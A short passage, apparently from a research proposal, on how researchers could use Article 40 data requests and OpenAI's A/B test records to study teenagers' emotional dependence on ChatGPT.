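OpenAI's A/B tests could provide the same evidence for less money. If the company had given a less affectionate version of ChatGPT to a random set of users for a year, researchers could compare how many people in each group later showed signs of dependence. They could request those results under Article 40, along with the dates of updates and monthly counts of teenage accounts that a classifier flags. But OpenAI would need to have already run a long enough test, because researchers can't use Article 40 to order an experiment.

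The team could answer most of the study's questions using data from the recruited teenagers, their donated chats and the OpenAI records. If the regulator decided that Article 40 doesn't cover ordinary chat, the team would lose the counts of severe dependence and the evidence from A/B tests, but it could still report on friendships and breaks. The team should apply for the records in the first year, because the decision could take a long time and a company may not keep old test results until the teenagers turn 18.
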